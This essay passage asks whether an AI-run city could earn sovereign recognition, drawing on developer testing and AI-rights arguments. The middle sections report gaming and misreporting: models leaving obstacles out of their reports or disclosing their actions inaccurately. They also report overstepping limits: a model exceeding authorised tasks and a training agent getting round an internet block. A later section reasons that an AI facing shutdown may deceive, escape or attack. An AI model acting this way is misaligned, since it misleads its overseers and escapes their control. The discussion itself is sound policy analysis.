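In October 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test about evading biological screening, in which an early variant without OpenAI's separate biological filters rarely refused requests, while variants with the full safeguards refused them from the start. After SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

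The test worked, since it exposed a fault that the company corrected before release. But an examiner who had certified the early variant would have certified a system that behaved differently from the updated one, even though both used the same underlying model.

An AI's claim to recognition would rest entirely on its record. If the developer retrained it, that record would belong to an earlier system, and residents would have to trust that the new one was similar enough. States also change, but they keep their recognition when they do. France is on its fifth republic and is still the same state. Its people and territory remained, and its recognition never depended on how well the Fourth Republic had governed.

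Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November. Kosovo spent about three and a half years under "standards before status" before the Security Council agreed to open talks. At one release every 75 days, a probation of that length would cover about seventeen versions. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

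A treaty could deal with this by recognising one fixed version, which inspectors could identify from a digital fingerprint of its weights. Any change would require new tests, much as aviation regulators re-examine an aircraft design after a major modification. This might work well for an AI that only schedules ambulances, but a city governed by an AI would soon have to update it to cope with new laws, new diseases and newly discovered security faults. Inspectors would also have to check the instructions, tools and filters around the model, because these affect its behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

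Another difficulty is that an AI can be copied. If a second city installed an identical AI, the first city's ten years of good government would be a reason to expect decent results there, but they could hardly give the copy a right to rule residents who had received none of the benefits.

### Sanctions and a capable AI

Governments lose most of their leverage once they grant recognition, and this commitment problem could be worse with an AI. New states are usually small and need loans, trade and aid, which other governments can still withhold. Sanctions on a city governed by an AI would hurt its residents first, and would influence the AI only if it cared about them or needed something from abroad.

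An AI ruler might also be able to retaliate. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to defeat. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute tested the model without the public version's safeguards, and breaking into a simulated network is much easier than resisting a determined government. Still, ministers would have to consider whether they could enforce conditions on a ruler with such abilities.

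On the other hand, an AI needs chips and electricity, and a data centre is much easier to disconnect than a guerrilla army in the mountains is to defeat. If the city rented its computing from a foreign company, it might be easier to sanction than any state in history. The objection is strongest against an AI that can defend its own computers or copy itself elsewhere, but refusing to recognise such an AI would not remove those abilities.

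### A precedent against every government

Spain and Cyprus refuse to recognise Kosovo largely because they fear separatists at home. A government with no separatists has less reason to worry about that precedent. But if states accepted that an AI could earn sovereignty by governing better than people do, even a competent and popular government would have to worry, because its opponents could point to any AI that ran hospitals more cheaply and ask why ministers should stay in charge. Most governments would therefore probably reject the principle, whatever they thought of the particular AI.

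Some states might still recognize an AI-run city. Israel, probably for strategic reasons, recognized Somaliland when other states had not, and an AI-run city with a useful port or a large supply of chips could attract similar support. The government of the developer's home country might also see an advantage in having an ally that its own companies had built. It could describe the city as a unique case, as Kosovo's supporters did with Kosovo. The city would then have won recognition mainly because it was useful to a powerful state.

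### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have already legislated against legal personhood for AI, a much more modest status than sovereignty. A legal person can hold rights and duties in law, and so can own property or sue. In 2022 Idaho denied this status to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah forbade its public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, in a law that also covers lakes, plants and the weather.

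These lists suggest that the legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rivers and lakes legal rights as about machines. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 dealt specifically with AI. It would declare AI systems incapable of consciousness and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing companies.

Such laws could not stop the United States from recognising an AI-run state, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that only the president can recognise foreign sovereigns. Personhood also differs from sovereignty, since corporations are legal persons without being states. But the laws are some evidence of how politicians would react to a request for recognition, and they rule out lesser rights that might be easier to justify.

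### How OpenAI decides what its models may do

Developers already give AI systems powers in stages and on conditions, and do the testing themselves. OpenAI would not let its staff use GPT-6 Astra widely until the model had passed alignment tests and completed a period of restricted use. Monitoring software alerts people who can stop the model's work. This resembles conditional and phased sovereignty, except that the powers are small and the company can take them back.

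In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

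According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing difficult work without stopping early, but it sometimes turned to outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with safety. The same problem would arise in government, because an AI that works around every obstacle to shorten hospital queues may also work around a court order.

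The model before GPT-6.1 had never exceeded its target in OpenAI's own test, so one version's good conduct had not carried over to the next. On 20 September a different agent, still in training, got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

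GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But according to the safety report, as quoted by thezvi, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The problem may have been much milder in the new model, but OpenAI itself judged whether it was mild enough.

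The decision on GPT-6.1 shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch because of how a model behaves. But OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and competing with Anthropic for business customers. Foreign governments would probably want an examiner more independent than OpenAI, especially after Britain vouched for Iraq while hoping to cut its own costs. Recognition would also be harder to reverse than a launch, since OpenAI can withdraw a model from sale.

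### Smaller rights that might make people safer

Refusing AI systems any legal standing may also be dangerous. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AIs some legal rights would protect people. They mean systems that pursue their own goals and could do serious harm. The law treats such a system as property, which its owner may retrain or shut down at any time. The system therefore has a reason to deceive its owner, escape or attack first, and people who realise this have a reason to shut it down before it acts.

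To illustrate the argument with made-up numbers, suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the victim 0. Each side then does better by attacking, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the peace and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping the peace.

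Now suppose the two sides can also trade, with courts to enforce their bargains, and that future trade adds 4 to what each gets from peace. Keeping the peace with a peaceful partner now gives a side 7, more than the 5 it would get by attacking. Peace is therefore stable if each side trusts the other to keep it, but it is not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

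Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Their argument does not depend on whether AIs can suffer. These rights would not give AIs authority over anyone, since companies have the same rights without governing a city.

Critics reply that an AI with property would still want things the law forbade, and that whatever limits legislators set, some systems would gain by secretly breaking them. That is true of people too. Most people obey the law because honest work pays well enough and crime is risky, but also because of their upbringing and their fear of disgrace, which an AI may lack.

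The argument also weakens as AI systems grow stronger. If an AI could easily defeat people, attacking might be worth 50 to it instead of 5, and the prospect of trade worth 4 would not deter it. These rights therefore look most promising for AI systems of roughly human ability, and people would still need to monitor those systems closely.

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have ruled out personhood for AI, which would make this policy hard to try there. There may be a way round such laws. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American company, bind it to follow a computer program's decisions and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this.

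### Dealing with an AI without recognising it

Governments often negotiate with authorities they do not recognise. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha. The text calls them the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, "which is not recognized by the United States as a state". The Geneva Conventions encourage the two sides in a civil war to make special agreements on humanitarian matters, and provide that applying the conventions' rules does not affect either side's legal status.

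The AI-run city's neighbours could do the same. They would need agreements on flights, epidemics and fugitives, and could include a clause saying that these did not amount to recognition. If the AI ran the power grid, engineers across the border would have to exchange data with it whatever their foreign ministry thought of its status.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes that lawmakers treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Such systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute financial trades with little human involvement. The paper argues that a society can check that power without giving the systems personhood or deciding whether they are conscious. A foreign ministry could likewise accept that an AI ran a city without accepting that it had any right to do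 so.

Their proposals assume a liberal democracy with working institutions, and the city might no longer be one. Calling an AI an actor could also help its developer avoid blame for what the AI did. An agreement with the city should therefore name a person or company that would pay if the AI broke the agreement.

An agreement can also strengthen a party that no state recognises. The United States promised in Doha to withdraw its troops, and the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, when no state recognised them as Afghanistan's government. A government that offered an AI more computing power in return for good behaviour would take a similar risk.
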